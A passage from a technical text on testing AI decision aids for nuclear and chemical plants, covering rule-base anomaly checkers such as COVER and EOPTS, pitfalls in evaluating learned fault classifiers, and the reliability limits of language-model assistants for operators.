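
The fourth row is a serious gap. A broken steam line, for example, can cool the reactor quickly and lower its pressure without raising either radiation reading, and the adviser would give no advice. The last row is harmless when all three readings are normal, since the crew then needs no advice. But normal pressure with high steam-line radiation could mean a small tube leak that the pumps are still making up for, so an engineer would have to decide whether that case needs a rule too.

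The number of combinations doubles with each added two-valued reading and passes a million at 20 readings. The Stanford team could check every combination because it had already sorted its rules into small groups. COVER, a later checker from Concordia University in Montreal, searched only combinations of readings that its other information suggested were related, such as readings used in the same rule or chain.

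### Anomalies that are not errors

Preece and colleagues stressed that an anomaly is a symptom of a probable error and may not be an error itself. Even when there is an error, the checker may point to the wrong rule. Deleting rule 2 would resolve the subsumed pair in the example, but rule 1 may be the faulty one if its author forgot the condition that steam-line radiation is normal. Deleting rule 1 instead would remove the contradiction in the third row of the table, but the adviser would fail to mention the pipe leak when both radiation readings were high. A program can't choose between these repairs, because the choice depends on how the plant behaves.

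The best evidence on real systems comes from Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*. They ran COVER on five knowledge bases, three in everyday use and two built as demonstrations. The developers had already tested all five to their satisfaction and delivered them to users. COVER still found anomalies, sometimes in large numbers, and many revealed real errors.

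A NASA system for diagnosing faults in a manoeuvring unit worn by astronauts contained a rule that could never fire. The rule was meant to detect a failure of the unit's automatic attitude control, but it required that control to be off while a gyroscope was on, a combination the system's own constraints ruled out. It should have required the control to be on. An operator would not have noticed the error, because its only effect was a missing warning.

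Other anomalies were harmless. A Bell Canada fault-diagnosis system had a specific rule for four warning lamps and a more general one for three of the same lamps. COVER correctly reported that the general rule subsumed the specific one, but the system gave the intended answer because it always tried the specific rule first. The developers left the rules alone because a repair would have made them more complicated. Preece and Shinghal still considered the arrangement a weakness, since the meaning of the rules depended on an undocumented order, and a maintainer who sorted them alphabetically could have changed the system's advice.

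COVER also reported a missing rule in the Bell Canada system for the case where the user had replaced a fuse that had not blown. No sensible user would replace a sound fuse, so the case needed no rule. An assessor should expect many warnings of this kind and ask the developer to record why each one is acceptable. Because of these warnings, the number of anomalies alone is a poor measure of a knowledge base's quality.

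Preece and Shinghal also compared how much effort the different checks take. The simplest checks examine one rule at a time, for instance for a condition that no reading or other rule can satisfy, and the work grows in proportion to the number of rules. They judged these checks the most useful, because they take little effort and the anomalies they find are likely to be real errors. Comparing pairs of rules takes more work. Following every chain of rules takes the most, because the number of paths is roughly the average number of conditions in a rule raised to the power of the average chain length. With three conditions per rule, chains of two rules give 9 paths and chains of ten give 59,049. Chains in the five systems were short, so COVER could check them all in practice.

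### EOPTS, a procedure tracker for boiling water reactors

The Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System (EOPTS) was a rule-based adviser of the size a nuclear plant might use. EPRI described it as an online expert system that reads the plant's condition, suggests which emergency operating procedures seem to apply, and tracks the steps operators take. It was meant to reduce the crew's workload and mistakes. The version for boiling water reactors, which make steam in the reactor vessel, had 601 rules and 380 inputs from the plant, refreshed every 8 seconds.

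The 601 rules form 180,300 possible pairs, far too many for a person to check by eye. An engineer who took one minute over each pair would need about 3,000 hours, while a computer can compare them all quickly. Even a computer cannot try every combination of inputs, because there would be more than 10¹¹⁴ combinations if each of the 380 inputs could only be high or normal.

A procedure tracker has an advantage over most expert systems because its knowledge already exists in writing. *Expert systems and nuclear safety*, a conference paper about an early programme by the NRC and EPRI, proposed verifying the tracker's design against the paper procedure and validating the tracker through tests with people. An engineer can find the rules that represent each step of the approved text, then look for rules that match no step.

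Translating written procedures into rules takes judgement. A procedure might tell the crew to act if the water level "cannot be maintained" above a limit. An operator can see from the trend and the available pumps that the level will soon fall below the limit, but a programmer must express this as a numerical test. A rule that triggers only once the level is below the limit may match the procedure's wording but advise the crew too late.

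To verify EOPTS, EPRI surveyed the relevant documents to decide what the verification should cover, then set up testing tools and a detailed method for using them. The team found issues in both the rule base and the kernel, the program at the centre of the system, so checking only the rules would have missed some of them. The team recorded how it resolved these issues.

In the verification report, EPRI explained how other utilities could carry out their own verification. Each plant had developed its own procedures from general emergency guidelines that associations of plant owners had written, so a plant that adapted EOPTS would change the system's rules to match its procedures. EPRI also wanted the system checked in a wide range of emergencies and operator actions, which requires running the program on well-chosen scenarios. Trials with crews separately test whether operators do better with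 the system.

### The gap in conventional software testing

*Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications* reports that when the NRC and EPRI began their joint project on expert systems, they expected the knowledge base to be the hardest part to certify and probably to need new techniques. Their surveys supported this expectation, as they found 153 conventional techniques that worked for everything except the knowledge base.

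According to EPRI, each technique for conventional code could detect between 2 and 52 types of defect, and between 21 and 50 techniques could detect each type. One technique may therefore catch an error that another misses. For the knowledge base, the survey of expert systems found only four static methods that were not already in the review of conventional testing.

A survey reported by EPRI, based on telephone interviews, site visits and a literature search, found that most developers who tested their expert systems did so only after finishing them, usually by trying cases without a systematic plan. By then a rule might already be part of several chains of inference, which makes it harder to correct safely. Developers can use a static checker much earlier, as soon as they have a few rules to compare.

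### The knowledge-base certification experiment

The NRC and EPRI project also tested whether checking tools help people find errors. EPRI called this test the first known behavioural experiment on any verification and validation method. The 20 participants came from three nuclear utilities, the NRC's Technical Training Center, the University of Maryland and two engineering contractors, EG&G Idaho and SAIC. SAIC also ran the study.

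Over three days, the participants examined two real nuclear expert systems. One tracked emergency operating procedures at boiling water reactors, a description that also fits EOPTS. The other assessed the safety of pressurised water reactors. Ten people worked on each system, five with the help of tools and five without. The four groups had similar experience in nuclear engineering and software.

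After training, every participant used four methods in sequence. In some, participants grouped the requirements and traced them to the parts of the knowledge base meant to implement them. In the others, they inspected the knowledge base directly for various kinds of error. The control groups used the best manual version of each method. EPRI explained that the other groups also received results from real or simulated checking tools, but still had to decide for themselves what was wrong.

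The researchers had planted faults in both systems, so they knew what there was to find. EPRI concluded that the tools significantly improved the detection of all types of defect, reduced false alarms and saved time. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, which summarised the experiment some years later, gives the most detailed figures.

| Measure | Result |
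|---|---|
| Faults found by groups with a tool | Almost twice as many as groups without one |
| Time taken by groups with a tool | 18 percent less |
| False faults reported by groups with a tool | Half as many |
| Planted faults found with VERITE, an improved version of COVER | 59 percent |
| Planted faults found with MetaCheck, a simulated tool | 69 percent |

Judging by these figures, the groups without a tool found only about a third of the planted faults, even though they knew the field and were looking for errors. Groups with a tool found a little under 2.4 times as many faults per hour. The drop in false alarms also matters for safety, because a reviewer who mistakes a correct rule for a faulty one may introduce an error by "repairing" it.

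The best result, 69 percent with MetaCheck, needs the most caution because MetaCheck was only a design for a more advanced version of VERITE. The researchers simulated its output using extra engineering information about the two systems. The result shows how much such output could help people, but not that a program could be built to produce it. It may also mean that a checker works better with more information about the plant, such as which readings can't occur together.

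The direction of the result is convincing, but an assessor shouldn't expect the same percentages in another plant, because groups of five are small and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than the ones developers make by accident. Even if the percentages are accurate, 41 percent of the planted faults went undetected with VERITE and 31 percent with MetaCheck, so a static check that finds no further errors is weak evidence that none remain.

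### Combining static checks with test runs

The nuclear experiment compared only different ways of reading the rules. A study at the University of Minnesota compared reading the rules with running the system, using a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. A simple static checker found 38 percent of the faults that researchers had introduced in the specification, 27 percent of those in the design and 19 percent of those in the implementation. Manual testing methods found between 54 and 92 percent, depending on the method and the stage. Preece considered the comparison unfair to static checking, because the tool could only compare pairs of rules and the system was small enough for people to test every case.

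Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, designed a more realistic trial. Their 207-rule system advised operators on the care of satellite batteries. Different people, working independently, planted about 25 plausible faults in each of three copies. The faults included typing mistakes, wrong numbers, missing conditions and deleted rules. The researchers then ran three tools on every copy: a checker for conflicts and redundancy, a checker for missing knowledge, and a program that generated test cases for the running system.

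The conflict checker found at least 35 percent of the faults in each copy, and the other two tools found at least 27 percent each. Together, the three tools found at least 61 percent. Fewer than 29 percent of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, so each tool found faults the others missed. The generated tests exercised no more than 46 percent of the rules, a limit the researchers accepted to save computing time. A plant would do well to use both static checks and test runs, since a good result from one is a poor substitute for the other.

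In about 2001, when the technology was already mature, Preece reviewed five such studies and concluded that very little was known about how well the methods worked. The studies used different systems, tools and types of fault, so nobody could combine their results into a general detection rate.

### Whether the rules are true of the plant

Static checks compare rules with each other, with declared constraints and with documents, but they can't show that the expert who supplied the knowledge was right. *Validating Underlying Knowledge*, a chapter in a guide to testing expert systems, warns that a knowledge base can represent an expert's beliefs correctly and still produce errors because the beliefs are wrong. It recommends using a system with unvalidated knowledge only where an error would have no serious consequence.

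Suppose that rules 1, 2 and 3 all define low reactor pressure as below 125 bar, but the crew needs to act at 135 bar. The rules are consistent with each other, so a checker finds nothing wrong, and the adviser gives no warning as the pressure falls from 135 to 125 bar. If the expert gave the figure of 125 in an interview, comparing the rules with the interview notes won't reveal the mistake either. An engineer has to check the figure against the safety analysis that set the limit.

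Rule 1 also assumes that radiation in the containment rises soon after a pipe leaks. But the escaping water may contain little radioactivity if the fuel is intact, and the monitor may be far from the break. Pressure could then be low for several minutes before the radiation reading becomes high, and the adviser would not diagnose the leak during that time. Records of real leaks could expose this error, but serious leaks are rare. A run on a full-scope simulator could also expose it, unless the simulator's designers made the same assumption.

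## Testing fault diagnosis learned from plant data

A developer trains a fault classifier on sensor records labelled "normal" or with the name of a fault and cut into short windows, such as 60 seconds of readings from 50 sensors. The trained model has no rules for an assessor to read. The assessor can inspect the data and the training code, but the main evidence comes from running the model on cases not used in training.

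Some models only detect that something is wrong, and they need no examples of faults. The developer describes normal operation statistically and sets a threshold for how far a new reading may depart from it. One long-established measure, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for readings that usually move together. Suppose a plant's pressure p and temperature t have a correlation of 0.9, and each is expressed as a number of standard deviations (the typical size of its fluctuations) above or below its average. The squared distance from normal is then:

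D² = (p² − 2 × 0.9 × p × t + t²) / (1 − 0.9²)

If pressure and temperature are both 1.5 above average, D² is about 2.4. If pressure is 1.5 above and temperature 1.5 below, D² is 45. An alarm threshold of 9.2 would pass 99 percent of normal readings that follow a bell curve. Only the second case exceeds it, although neither reading looks unusual by itself.

Naming the fault is harder, because the model needs labelled examples of every fault it should recognise.

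### Why most fault data come from simulators

There are few real records of serious reactor faults, such as a broken cooling pipe, and nobody will deliberately cause such faults to collect more data. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) gives this shortage as the reason for using a simulator of the CPR1000, a Chinese pressurised water reactor. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) describes several other nuclear fault detectors whose developers also relied on simulated plants.

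Real records can supply some of the data needed. For *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), researchers collected about 56 hours of normal data, including start-ups and shutdowns, from 33 operations of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. But they had to create the anomalies by inserting false readings into the records.

With a simulator, the developer knows exactly which fault occurred, how large it was and when it began, and can repeat it at many sizes. But the diagnostic model learns the plant as the simulator represents it, including any errors in that representation.

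### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Researchers mostly test fault diagnosis methods for chemical plants on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It models a plant with a reactor, condenser, compressor, separator and stripper, and produces 52 variables, of which 41 are measurements and 11 are settings that the control system can change. In the usual test run, the simulator records a sample every three minutes for 48 hours and introduces a fault after eight hours, which gives 160 samples of normal operation followed by 800 with the fault present.

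The faults include sudden changes in a feed, random variations, a slow shift in the reaction's chemistry and sticking valves, according to *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026). Faults 16 to 20 have no identified cause. A classifier can learn to label them, but nobody can check whether it has found the right cause.

The benchmark is good for comparing methods under identical conditions because everyone can run the same faults, but published scores often come from different conditions. *Attention-enhanced spatiotemporal deep learning for predictive maintenance in oil and gas assets* points out that some papers leave out faults 3, 9 and 15 because they are difficult, though its own tests include them. Leaving them out can raise a score substantially. For example, a classifier that scores 98 percent on the other 18 faults and 30 percent on these three would average 88 percent over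 all 21.

The usual detection rate can also hide long delays. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) defines it as the percentage of faulty samples that a method flags. A detector that flags 90 percent of the 800 faulty samples may have missed scattered samples, or it may have missed the first 80, a delay of four hours. An assessor should therefore ask for the time to detection of each fault.

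Researchers have been tuning methods on these simulated faults for three decades. It is reasonable to require a new method to score well on them, but a high score is weak evidence that the method will work at a particular refinery with its own equipment, sensors and maintenance history.

### Splitting the data by event

Developers normally hold back part of their data for testing. If they cut a record into 60-second windows that each start one second after the last, neighbouring windows share 59 seconds of data. A random split then puts near-copies of training windows into the test set, so the model can score well by recognising them.

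To prevent leakage between training and test data, *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) cuts each record into larger chunks, assigns whole chunks to training or testing, and only then divides them into windows. It also calculates the scaling of the readings from the training data alone. For plant accidents, assigning whole events to training or testing is even safer, since two chunks of one accident still have the same cause and size.

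The CPR1000 data contain 17,200 samples of loss-of-coolant accidents, taken once a second, but cover only 20 break sizes. The developers divided their data between training, validation and testing in the ratio 6:2:2. A fifth of the accident data is 3,440 test cases if each sample counts as a case, but only four if each break size does.

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a study of bearing faults, measured how much a poor split between training and test data inflates a score. The study kept the training data fixed and changed only the test set. If both had changed, it would have been unclear whether a lower score came from removing the near-copies or from training on less varied data.

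Even the way normal data are split can change results greatly. Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026), in *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, tested four simple detectors on a public set of simulated reactor accidents, with 96 readings taken every 10 seconds. They used 110,369 samples from the set's 17 accident types, but it has only 302 samples of normal operation, or about 50 minutes. They set each detector's threshold on 200 normal samples and kept 102 to measure false alarms.

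The best detector, which used the Mahalanobis distance, flagged 96.6 percent of the accident samples. When Ohemeng and Sheldon tested it on 102 normal samples chosen at random, it raised one false alarm, a rate of 0.98 percent. When they instead trained it on the first 200 samples and tested it on the last 102, the false alarm rate rose to more than 30 percent.

They consider the random split valid for estimating false alarms, because the plant's state drifted during the 50 minutes and more than half of the readings had different distributions in the earlier and later parts. That is a fair statistical argument, but a detector in a control room always works on data recorded after its training. The result from the split by time is therefore the more relevant warning for an assessor, and the remedy is a much longer record of normal operation.

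The sample-level figure also doesn't show that the detector was weak on load rejections, in which the generator suddenly loses much of its electrical demand. It flagged only 70.6 percent of the samples in these events. The plant's controls partly compensate, so the readings stay close to normal. In one run, the distance took about 4,000 seconds, more than an hour, to fully clear the threshold.

### Faults outside the training set

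A classifier trained on ten faults can only output those ten labels or "normal". If a different fault occurs, it can't output the correct label, as *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) explains. Many classifiers also convert their scores into probabilities that must add up to 100 percent, so they can still assign a high probability to a wrong label, such as 97 percent to "tube leak", when the fault is unfamiliar.

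The assessor can test how the model handles an unfamiliar fault by removing every example of that fault from the training data, retraining the model and then presenting the fault. It is better to remove a whole family of related faults. If the assessor withholds a 10 percent pipe break but leaves breaks of 7.5 and 12.5 percent in the training data, the test shows only whether the model can interpolate between those sizes.

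Ohemeng and Sheldon cite a test of this kind, which used the same accident data and withheld whole families of accidents. The best method scored 0.88 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.82 means the method would rank a randomly chosen unknown accident as stranger than a randomly chosen known one 82 percent of the time. In Ohemeng and Sheldon's own test, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.999 at separating accidents from normal operation, which is a much easier task.

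A system's errors on cases outside its training data can also be dangerous. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) describes a system that predicted whether a control action would have a safe outcome. In a set of severe accidents beyond its training data, it classed unsafe outcomes as safe at a significant rate. An assessor should count these errors separately from false warnings, because overall accuracy gives both the same weight.

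### Failed and drifting sensors

A leak adviser may have to work when one of its gauges has failed, so the assessor should repeat the fault tests with readings that are missing, frozen at their last value, stuck at an extreme or slowly drifting. Drift is the hardest to catch. *MSQPSO-Optimized MSCC-CAE for Sensor Fault Detection and Localization in Small Modular Reactors* notes that gradual sensor faults develop slowly and have subtle early signs.

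Ohemeng and Sheldon added a slowly wandering error to ten readings in their normal test data. They intended it to represent a cyberattack, but the test is also relevant to sensors that drift through wear. They compared the Mahalanobis distance with principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises the readings as a few main patterns and flags whatever those patterns do not reproduce.

| Test data | Samples flagged by Mahalanobis distance | Samples flagged by PCA |
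|---|---|---|
| Drift of up to 0.5 standard deviations | 1.5% | 36.9% |
| Drift of up to 1 standard deviation | 5.6% | 87.2% |
| Drift of up to 2 standard deviations | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Simulated accidents | 96.6% | 89.6% |

PCA detected sensor drift better than the other method, although it did worse on accidents. It had an advantage in the drift test because Ohemeng and Sheldon put the errors into the readings that vary most, which PCA models most closely. It also raised more false alarms on undisturbed data, 4.9 percent against 0.98 percent. The table therefore doesn't prove that PCA is the better drift detector in general, but it does show that a good score on accidents can't replace a sensor test.

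Claims of robustness also need scrutiny. Stefenon and Yow (2026) present a neural network for nuclear plants in *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization*, whose full title calls the network "robust to sensor drift". They imitated faulty sensors by copying readings from simulated accidents into records of normal operation, which they acknowledge does not fully model gradual drift. The simulated accidents were extreme, with values up to 1,000 percent of normal.

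Their main comparisons also used only 10 to 30 samples with five readings each. With 10 samples, their network reached 96.7 percent accuracy and the best other method reached 86.7 percent, a difference of about one sample. They tuned their own network but left the other methods at default settings. With 30 samples, two standard methods matched it at 97.8 percent. These results may justify a larger trial, but they don't justify relying on the network when a gauge drifts.

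The PUR-1 researchers created a more realistic sensor test from real records. They took 120 seconds of normal operation and then inserted 70 seconds of neutron counts from a reactor shutdown, with a gradual 10-second transition, so that the reactor seemed to have tripped when it had not. They also prepared two sets of unusual but harmless manoeuvres that a poor detector would mistake for faults.

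### From the simulator to the plant

Distribution shift begins when a developer connects a simulator-trained model to a plant. Ohemeng and Sheldon list several causes. Their simulator does not reproduce real sensor noise and calibration errors well, and in a real reactor the relationships between readings change with fuel use, control rod positions and water chemistry. They regard their results as an upper bound on how well the detectors would perform in the field.

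A change in operating conditions can make fault diagnosis less reliable, even when the plant stays the same. The CPR1000 developers simulated every accident at full power, so their results provide little evidence about performance at 40 percent power. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) measures the effect of changing conditions on a version of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process with 28 faults, a healthy state and six operating modes. Without any adaptation to the mode under test, a classifier scored 79 out of 100 on average, with scores ranging from 67 in one mode to 89 in another.

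Adaptation methods use data from the new conditions to adjust the model. One method raised the average score to about 85 but lowered the score from 89 to 85 in the mode where the unadapted classifier had done best. An assessor should therefore ask for results in each mode, because the average can rise even when the score falls in the mode the plant uses most.

*Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning* describes a model trained on one simulator and tested on the simulator of a different type of plant, which stood in for a real one. The paper reports that the model still diagnosed accidents properly. This is a harder test than using one simulator throughout, although both simulators may leave out the same features of real plants, such as noisy sensors.

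Engineers can test the model on normal operation by running it on months of recorded plant data, covering start-ups, maintenance and changes of load, and counting its false alarms. They can also use small real disturbances, such as a pump trip, to test part of its diagnosis. There is usually no plant data for large accidents, so any claim about how well the model diagnoses them depends on the simulator being accurate enough, which has to be justified separately.

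### Calibrated confidence and the answer "unknown"

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. If a classifier gives 200 diagnoses at about 90 percent confidence, around 180 should be correct. If only 150 are, the accuracy of those diagnoses is 75 percent, and operators will trust the model too much.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible faults instead of a single answer. Suppose a developer has a trained classifier and 99 labelled events that were not used in training. For each event, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true fault, so a high number means a poor result. To include the true fault at least 90 percent of the time, the developer sorts the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If it is 0.85, the system will list every fault with a probability of at least 0.15. For a new case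 with probabilities of 0.60 for tube leak, 0.30 for pipe leak and 0.07 for steam-line break, the system would list "tube leak or pipe leak".

The method works with any classifier and does not require normally distributed data. But *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the guarantee assumes old and new data are exchangeable, which roughly means that they could have come in any order from the same source. If the 99 events come from a simulator and the new one comes from a plant, that assumption may not hold.

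The guarantee also holds only on average, as *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) stresses. If common faults make up 90 percent of cases and the list includes the true fault in 95 percent of those, it could miss more than half of the rare faults and still be right in 90 percent of all cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) reports no known earlier use of the method in nuclear engineering.

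A plant can develop faults that were not in the training data, so the system also needs a way to reject a case. Open-set recognition tests whether a new case is similar enough to any of the training faults, and if it isn't, the system answers "unknown". Kim, Chae and Koo (2024) applied this method to nuclear plants in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*.

The assessor needs to measure how often the system answers "unknown" for both new and known faults, because a system that always gave that answer would never misname a new fault. For example, one threshold might produce "unknown" for 60 of 100 new faults and 2 of 100 known ones, while a stricter threshold might produce it for 90 new faults and 25 known ones. The stricter setting is probably better in a nuclear control room. Emergency procedures that start from symptoms still work without a diagnosis,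 so an unnecessary "unknown" does little harm, while a confident wrong diagnosis could send the crew to the wrong equipment.

### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose the model passes every test. If its true chance of failing on one demand is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

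(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the model has to pass about 3,000 tests in a row. If it fails once, the total rises to about 4,700. Showing a rate below one in a million, the figure Bye mentioned for nuclear process control, would take about 3 million tests without a failure. A fifth of the CPR1000 accident data contains only four break sizes. If the model passed one test for each, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 53 percent by the exact formula.

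Three thousand simulated accidents of 15 minutes each would take 750 hours in real time. The simulator that Stefenon and Yow used can run up to 16 times faster, so they might take two days. Choosing the accidents is much harder, because the formula applies only if the tests are drawn from the same mix of faults, fault sizes, operating modes and sensor problems as real demands. If 2 percent of real faults are of kinds missing from the tests, the model could fail on all of them, and after 3,000 passes the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 2.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

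3,000 time steps from one accident are closer to one test than to 3,000. If the developer retrains the model, the count of tests starts again, because the earlier passes belong to a different model.

### Why most alarms can be false

A very accurate fault detector may still raise mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of faults and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of normal checks. If a fault is present in one of every 10,000 checks, the detector will average about ten false alarms for each correct one.

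- real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.001 = about 10
- share of alarms that are real: 0.99 / (0.99 + 10) = about 9 percent

Detecting every fault would barely change the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

Benchmarks contain a much higher proportion of faults than normal plant operation does, so they understate the share of alarms that would be false in a plant. On a Tennessee Eastman run with 160 normal and 800 faulty samples, a detector that detects 99 percent of faulty samples and has a false-positive rate of 5 percent raises 792 real alarms and 8 false ones, so 99 percent of its alarms are real. If only one check in 10,000 involved a fault, about 0.2 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real.

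The false-positive rate also has to be low enough for the number of checks a detector makes in a shift. A detector that checks every 10 seconds makes 8,640 checks a day, so a false-positive rate of 1 percent means about 86 false flags a day. Ohemeng and Sheldon reported one false alarm in 102 samples, which gave a 95 percent interval of 0.02 to 5.34 percent for the true rate. At 8,640 checks a day, that is between about 2 and 460 false flags, a range that includes both a useful system and one that operators would soon switch off.

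Developers often reduce false alarms by requiring the system to flag a fault on several consecutive checks before it raises an alarm. If false flags were independent and each check had a 0.1 percent chance of producing one, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion. In a real plant, the same noisy sensor or unusual manoeuvre can cause all three, so the reduction is much smaller, and an engineer has to measure it on plant records. Waiting for the extra checks also delays every real alarm.

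### Diagnosis from physical models

The leaking tank illustrates the main alternative to learning from examples, which is to use a physical model. The model uses equations for the conservation of mass and energy to predict what the sensors should read, and the program looks at the difference between the predicted and actual readings, called the residual. For the tank, the residual is the missing 5 kilograms a second, and the program doesn't need an example of an earlier leak to find it.

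An assessor can check the equations in a physics-based model against the plant's drawings and work out in advance which leaks are too small to find. If a tank's two flow meters both read about 50 kilograms a second, and each is accurate to 1 percent with independent errors, the combined error is about 0.7 kilograms a second. A leak of 5 kilograms a second would stand out clearly, but one of 0.5 would not. Engineers can find such limits in a learned model only by testing it.

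Other methods use cause and effect without full equations. Stefenon and Yow describe one that draws the plant as a network of arrows between variables, each marked to show whether a rise in the first variable raises or lowers the second. The program follows the arrows backward from the abnormal readings to possible causes, then forward to check what else each cause should have changed.

The drawback of using a model is the work of building it and keeping it up to date. Mass balances are simple, but boiling water, fouled heat exchangers and complex reactions are hard to describe accurately, and an error in the equations looks like a fault in the plant. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) uses data alone because it treats the mathematical model of the Tennessee Eastman process as unavailable. Many chemical plants also have no model available.

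The physical model should make the diagnosis where its equations are good, because it can give reasonable results for a leak nobody has simulated. A learned model is more useful for patterns that are difficult to express as equations, such as vibration in a worn bearing. Many developers combine the two, for example by training a classifier on the physical model's residuals. These hybrids still need the tests for learned models, since the classifier may receive a combination of residuals that never occurred in training.

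### What feature attributions prove

Feature-attribution methods try to explain a diagnosis by estimating how much each reading contributed to it. SHAP, one of the best known, calculates how much the model's output changes when each reading becomes available, averaged over the orders in which the readings could be added.

Suppose a classifier gives a tube leak a probability of 0.1 with no readings, 0.5 with pressure alone, 0.3 with steam-line radiation alone and 0.9 with both. Pressure adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.5. Radiation adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3. The two shares add up to the full rise of 0.8.

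These numbers describe the model's calculation, and they would be the same if the pressure reading came from a broken gauge. They also do not identify the cause in the plant. If a reactor's cooling water becomes too warm, the control system may open the cooling valve further and hold the reactor at its normal temperature. The method may then attribute the fault to the valve, even though the valve is working properly. When two readings carry nearly the same information, the method may divide the credit between them in a way that has little physical meaning.

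*Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) applies SHAP to Tennessee Eastman and adds causal analysis, which is useful because SHAP alone does not identify causes. However, a plausible causal explanation is easy to accept after the event, particularly for an engineer who already knows what the fault was. Håkansson and Blackett (2025) still list explainability among the main open challenges in their review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*.

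An assessor can test explanations in a simulator, where the cause of a fault is known, by counting how often the readings nearest the cause are among the three ranked highest in the explanation. They can also replace a highlighted reading with a normal value and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it doesn't, the explanation misdescribes the model. Explanations that pass both tests can help developers catch a classifier that relies on something irrelevant, such as the simulator's clock, and they give operators a short list of gauges to check against a second instrument.

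## Testing assistants built on language models

During a disturbance, an operator has little time to interpret a list of residuals or feature attributions. A language model can turn that output into sentences. For the leaking tank, it could name the possible causes and suggest checking the second gauge. It can also find the relevant step of an approved procedure and answer follow-up questions such as "How long until the pump draws in air?"

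None of these jobs requires the language model to make the diagnosis. In some designs a separate program diagnoses the fault and the model only explains it, while in others the model interprets the plant data itself. An assessor needs to know which design a system uses before planning tests.

### Invented facts, rewording and silent updates

A language model continues a text without checking that it is true, so it may name a valve that the plant doesn't have or cite a pressure limit that appears in no procedure. Its general knowledge of reactors can also be weak. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, a freely available model that runs on one workstation, on 14 papers from the NRC's former fundamentals examination for reactor operators, with 697 four-choice questions in all. The unmodified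 model answered 51.94 percent correctly and reached the NRC's 80 percent pass mark on none of the papers. After extra training on 3,577 other examination questions with worked solutions, and with a search program supplying handbook passages, it passed 8 of the 14. Even passing all 14 would leave much of an operator's job untested, because the examination doesn't cover emergency operating procedures or the limits of a particular plant, and it supplies four possible answers to each question, which operators don't get at work.

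A model's answer can change with the wording of the question. The same evidence answers "Is the relief valve closed?" and "Is the relief valve stuck open?", but a model may answer yes to whichever one the operator asks. Even an identical question can produce different answers, because most products choose among the likely next words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Lowering it makes repeated answers more alike, but they can still be wrong.

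Many assistants send each question to the supplier's computers. If the supplier replaces the model, the answers can change while the screens, documents and product name at the plant stay the same. A plant can prevent this by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, as Hwang and colleagues did. This also lets an auditor inspect the model and its search index.

Changes that the plant makes itself need testing too. Hwang and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the handbooks into passages for the search program. Before the extra training, Gemma did slightly better with passages that followed the handbooks' own sections, scoring 64.56 percent against 62.27 percent. Afterwards it did better with passages of fixed length, scoring 79.77 percent against 77.62 percent. Chance may account for part of these small gaps, but a developer who chose the search settings before training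 the model would have no reason to assume they were still the best.

### Argonne's design: a physics-based diagnosis that the model explains

In the design of Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, the diagnosis comes from PRO-AID, Argonne's physics-based tool. It works as follows:

1. The plant's sensors send temperatures, flows and other readings to PRO-AID.
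2. PRO-AID checks the readings against its equations for the plant and works out the residuals. Where the plant has no sensor, it calculates a "virtual" reading from the others.
3. Each fault disturbs a particular set of residuals, so PRO-AID can work back from the disturbed set to the possible faults.
4. A conventional program, the "symbolic engine", collects the sensors, residuals and diagnosis that bear on the operator's question.
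5. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, writes an answer from that material.

The symbolic engine limits the information GPT-4 receives, which should make it less likely to invent things. Limiting the input was also practical, because this version of GPT-4 could take in only about 12 pages of text at a time.

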